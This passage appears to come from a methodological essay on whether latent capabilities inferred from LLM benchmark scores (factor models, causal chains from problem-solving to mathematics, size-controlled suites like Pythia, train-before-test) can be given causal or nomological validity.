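The arrows from capabilities to scores raise the more basic question of whether an LLM's "reasoning" is the kind of thing that can cause anything. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They conclude that researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

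*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, published a year earlier by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, adds a restriction. It argues that latent variables make sense only if they refer to something real, but that the usual models concern differences *between* test-takers. In its example, John's intelligence gives him a 70% chance of solving an easy sum. This could mean that John would succeed on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level always succeed and the rest never do. The factor model is the same either way, and nobody can check which is true, because that would require asking John the same question repeatedly and wiping his memory each time.

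Researchers *can* do this with an LLM, because it need not carry any memory from one run to the next. The Open LLM Leaderboard scores BIG-Bench Hard by taking an LLM's most probable option as its answer. That answer is the same every time, apart from small numerical differences, so the second reading applies here. A capability estimated from such data summarizes how LLMs differ from one another and need not correspond to any one thing inside a particular LLM.

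Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks the causal account asks too much of LLM research. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble reasoning. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside LLMs have mostly found narrow ones, such as those for addition or facts about Paris. Kearns suggests intervening on the circuits behind capabilities to get causal evidence, but nobody has yet identified a convincing set of circuits for something as broad as reasoning.

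Freiesleben prefers the older account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955. They defined an attribute by its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other attributes and to observable behavior. In such a network, reasoning might consist of tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and be related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence. Researchers write down the network first, then build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the correlations match the network. If they do not, either the benchmarks or the network could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

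Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its ordinary meaning. Kearns calls it misguided to import such theories whole, but Freiesleben expects the network to need revision for LLMs. The failure of the four-ability model that Ilić and Gignac had planned may support Kearns's objection, but 12 leaderboard tests were a weak basis for measuring four human abilities.

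The choice between the accounts affects what a researcher may say about size. In a nomological network, "factual recall rises with log size" can help define factual recall, and Kearns's γ can serve as an estimate of that relation. But the network does not imply that improving the capability would improve the scores. Borsboom and colleagues objected to the older account on the grounds that correlations are "not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben accepts that correlations do not establish causes, but replies that real causes would produce such correlations, so a network that does not match the correlations can be ruled out.

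### One capability or two

A causal claim about a capability also requires knowing how many distinct capabilities there are, and testing each LLM once may not be enough to find out. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (VanderWeele and Batty, 2020) proves that two distinct factors that affect each other over time can look like one.

Suppose that comprehension and mathematics reinforce each other during training, so that after each stage

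new comprehension = 0.8 × comprehension + 0.2 × mathematics

new mathematics = 0.2 × comprehension + 0.8 × mathematics

The sum of the two abilities stays the same, while the difference between them shrinks to 60% of its previous value at every stage. An LLM that starts at 2 on comprehension and 0 on mathematics reaches 1.08 and 0.92 after five stages. If researchers test many such LLMs at the end, the two abilities will be almost perfectly correlated, and a single factor will fit.

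In the general version, a matrix B holds the factors' effects on each other, and the outcome depends on the result of applying B many times. Repeated application removes the patterns that B shrinks and keeps those it leaves unchanged. With two factors, both patterns can remain only if B leaves everything unchanged, which means that neither factor affects the other.

The proof requires new influences on the factors to die away quickly. It also requires the coefficients to be finely balanced. If those above were 0.7 and 0.2, the sum would shrink too, and in the long run there would be no common factor. LLM training may not meet these conditions, especially since developers often add a burst of instruction tuning at the end. Even without these conditions, VanderWeele and Batty's more general point holds: if one factor affects another, a single round of testing cannot distinguish covariance due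 to that effect from covariance due to a shared factor. Their example is anxiety and depression, which some psychologists have merged into general distress based on one-factor results, even though long-term studies suggest that each leads to the other.

Fit tests can also favor two factors when only one exists. VanderWeele's slides include a simulation with six indicators that all load at 0.9 on one factor. He cut off the low values of three indicators and the high values of the other three. With 1,000 simulated cases, the tests overwhelmingly rejected a one-factor model, and a two-factor model fitted very well.

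Hard benchmark tasks often cannot distinguish between weak LLMs, which all score near chance, and easy tasks often cannot distinguish between strong ones. A single capability measured by easy, medium and hard subtasks could therefore produce a pattern much like Kearns's three main factors, which rise at successively larger model sizes. His transformation of the scores should help, but it cannot recover differences between LLMs that are mostly guessing.

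### A causal chain from problem-solving to mathematics

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that general problem-solving causally affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. The evidence is scores on six benchmarks for over 1,500 LLMs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, each fine-tuned from one of four base models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

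Jin and colleagues treat the base LLM as a common cause of all the capabilities and analyze the LLMs fine-tuned from each base separately. This also controls for model size, because fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters. Size therefore cannot explain why scores correlate among LLMs that share a base.

Covariances alone cannot determine which way the arrows point, so their method uses more information from the scores. Within each group, independent component analysis splits the scores into separate sources of variation, which works only if the sources are not normally distributed. The researchers then look for three capabilities that relate to the benchmarks in the same way in all four groups and that the sources affect in a fixed order. The first source acts directly on the first capability and reaches the others only through it, and so on down the chain. They try every order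 and keep the one that leaves the sources closest to independent. Their measure of the remaining dependence was 0.04, where 0 means a perfect chain.

The first capability draws on every benchmark except IFEval, the instruction-following test, and most heavily on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. The second is a mixture of IFEval and MATH, and the third is almost identical to the MATH score. For the descendants of Llama-3-8B, the estimated equation for the second capability is

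z₂ = 2.76z₁ + 24ε₂

where ε₂ has a standard deviation of 1. Since z₁ has a standard deviation of 5.69 in that group, it accounts for about 30% of the variance in z₂.

The chain depends on the base LLM being the only important common cause of the three capabilities. But people who fine-tune LLMs differ in skill, and good data and a careful recipe may improve all three capabilities, while a botched merge may damage them all. The method cannot distinguish such a cause from a capability. It could appear as a source that affects almost every benchmark, and Jin and colleagues interpret z₁ as a general capability because it has a positive influence on nearly all of them.

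Jin and colleagues also selected their four base LLMs from the eight most common ones on the leaderboard. They left out three with a clearly different pattern of scores, and a fourth, Qwen2-7B, because the chain fitted best without it. Some of the good fit is therefore a result of selection, and they say that their causal conclusions apply only to the four that remained.

The names of the capabilities are another weak point. The data determine each capability only up to a mixture with the ones before it, so the researchers chose the version of each that best matched a single benchmark. The "instruction-following" capability still contains a good deal of the MATH score, so a link from it to mathematics is less surprising.

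Jin and colleagues also tried an intervention, which is more than most studies of this kind offer. They fine-tuned base LLMs directly on IFEval and tested them again:

| Base LLM | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

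MATH scores rose by a few points for the two Qwen LLMs but not for Llama-3-8B, whose IFEval score rose twice as much. Gemma's result does not count against the chain, because Gemma was not one of its four base models. The difference between Qwen and Llama agrees with the chain in one respect: the estimated effect of instruction following on mathematics was larger for Qwen. Llama-3-8B may also have been too weak at mathematics for better instruction following to help.

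Where MATH scores did improve, the LLM may have simply presented its answers in the required format. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may come partly from instruction following rather than better mathematics. In that case, instruction following affects the MATH score directly, and the arrow to a mathematical capability is wrong. Because the third capability is practically the MATH score, their data cannot separate an effect on the capability from an effect on the score.

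Size becomes relevant again when Jin and colleagues advise developers to scale up pretraining because gains in general capability will improve the capabilities further down the chain. They support this with a curve relating BIG-Bench Hard scores to pretraining compute (R² = 0.57). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same leaderboard, where the upper limit of the leading principal component clearly rises with compute while those of the next two are almost flat. Both results compare different base LLMs, so they are open to the confounding that Jin and colleagues avoided when they analyzed each base separately.

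### Training LLMs that differ only in size

The direct way to deal with confounding is to train LLMs for that purpose. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a suite of LLMs in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained all eight on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, and trained a second set of eight the same way on a deduplicated version of the text. Within each set, larger LLMs cannot be scoring higher because of better data or because the researchers withheld LLMs that scored poorly.

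Comparing the final LLMs gives the effect of size at a fixed number of training tokens. The suite also has 154 saved checkpoints for each LLM, which allow a rough comparison at fixed compute. The 2.8-billion-parameter LLM had used as much compute halfway through training as the 1.4-billion one had at the end. This comparison is somewhat biased against the larger LLM, because developers lower the learning rate during training, and much of the benefit of lowering it comes after the halfway point. The checkpoints also provide repeated measurements of the same test-takers over time, which VanderWeele and Batty find missing in most factor analyses.

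If the slopes of Pythia's scores on size were not proportional to the loadings, differences in training data could not explain the mismatch, as they could on a leaderboard. But eight sizes are far too few to estimate the loadings of 19 subtasks, so the loadings would have to be estimated from other LLMs. Even the largest Pythia LLM scores close to chance on MMLU, so the suite provides little evidence about the harder benchmarks. The results also apply to only one architecture and one collection of text.

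Later suites fill some of these gaps. PolyPythias repeats the training of each of the smaller sizes with nine new random seeds, which shows how much scores vary by chance. DataDecide, from the Allen Institute for AI, trains LLMs of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. A researcher can therefore separate the effect of size from that of the corpus and check whether size matters more with some corpora than with others. However, the larger LLMs are trained on proportionally more tokens, so the measured effect of size is the combined effect of adding parameters and tokens. Hubble, the suite with inserted test questions, has LLMs of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained with and without the insertions. Comparing them shows how much more a larger LLM gains from leaked questions, which is one of the possible direct effects of size.

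### Giving every LLM the same preparation

A cheaper intervention uses LLMs that already exist. Developers prepare their LLMs for popular benchmarks to different degrees, often by including similar questions in the training data. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) evened out this preparation across 61 LLMs and 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning each LLM on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it on that benchmark. Afterward, the rankings on different benchmarks agreed much more closely, and a single dimension described nearly all of the variation in the table of scores.

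This is evidence that some of the separate factors in ordinary leaderboard data reflect uneven preparation rather than separate capabilities. It also counts against uneven preparation as the source of the dominant factor, since that factor became stronger when preparation was equal.

Fine-tuning the LLMs on the same questions leaves open whether the remaining dimension is size. It did not change how many parameters each LLM had or what it had learned in pretraining, so the dimension would remain whether it was a proxy for scale or a general capability. A large LLM may also learn more than a small one from the same questions, in which case equal preparation would widen the gap between them. The fine-tuned scores also measure what an LLM can do after training for the task, which may differ from what it can do as released.
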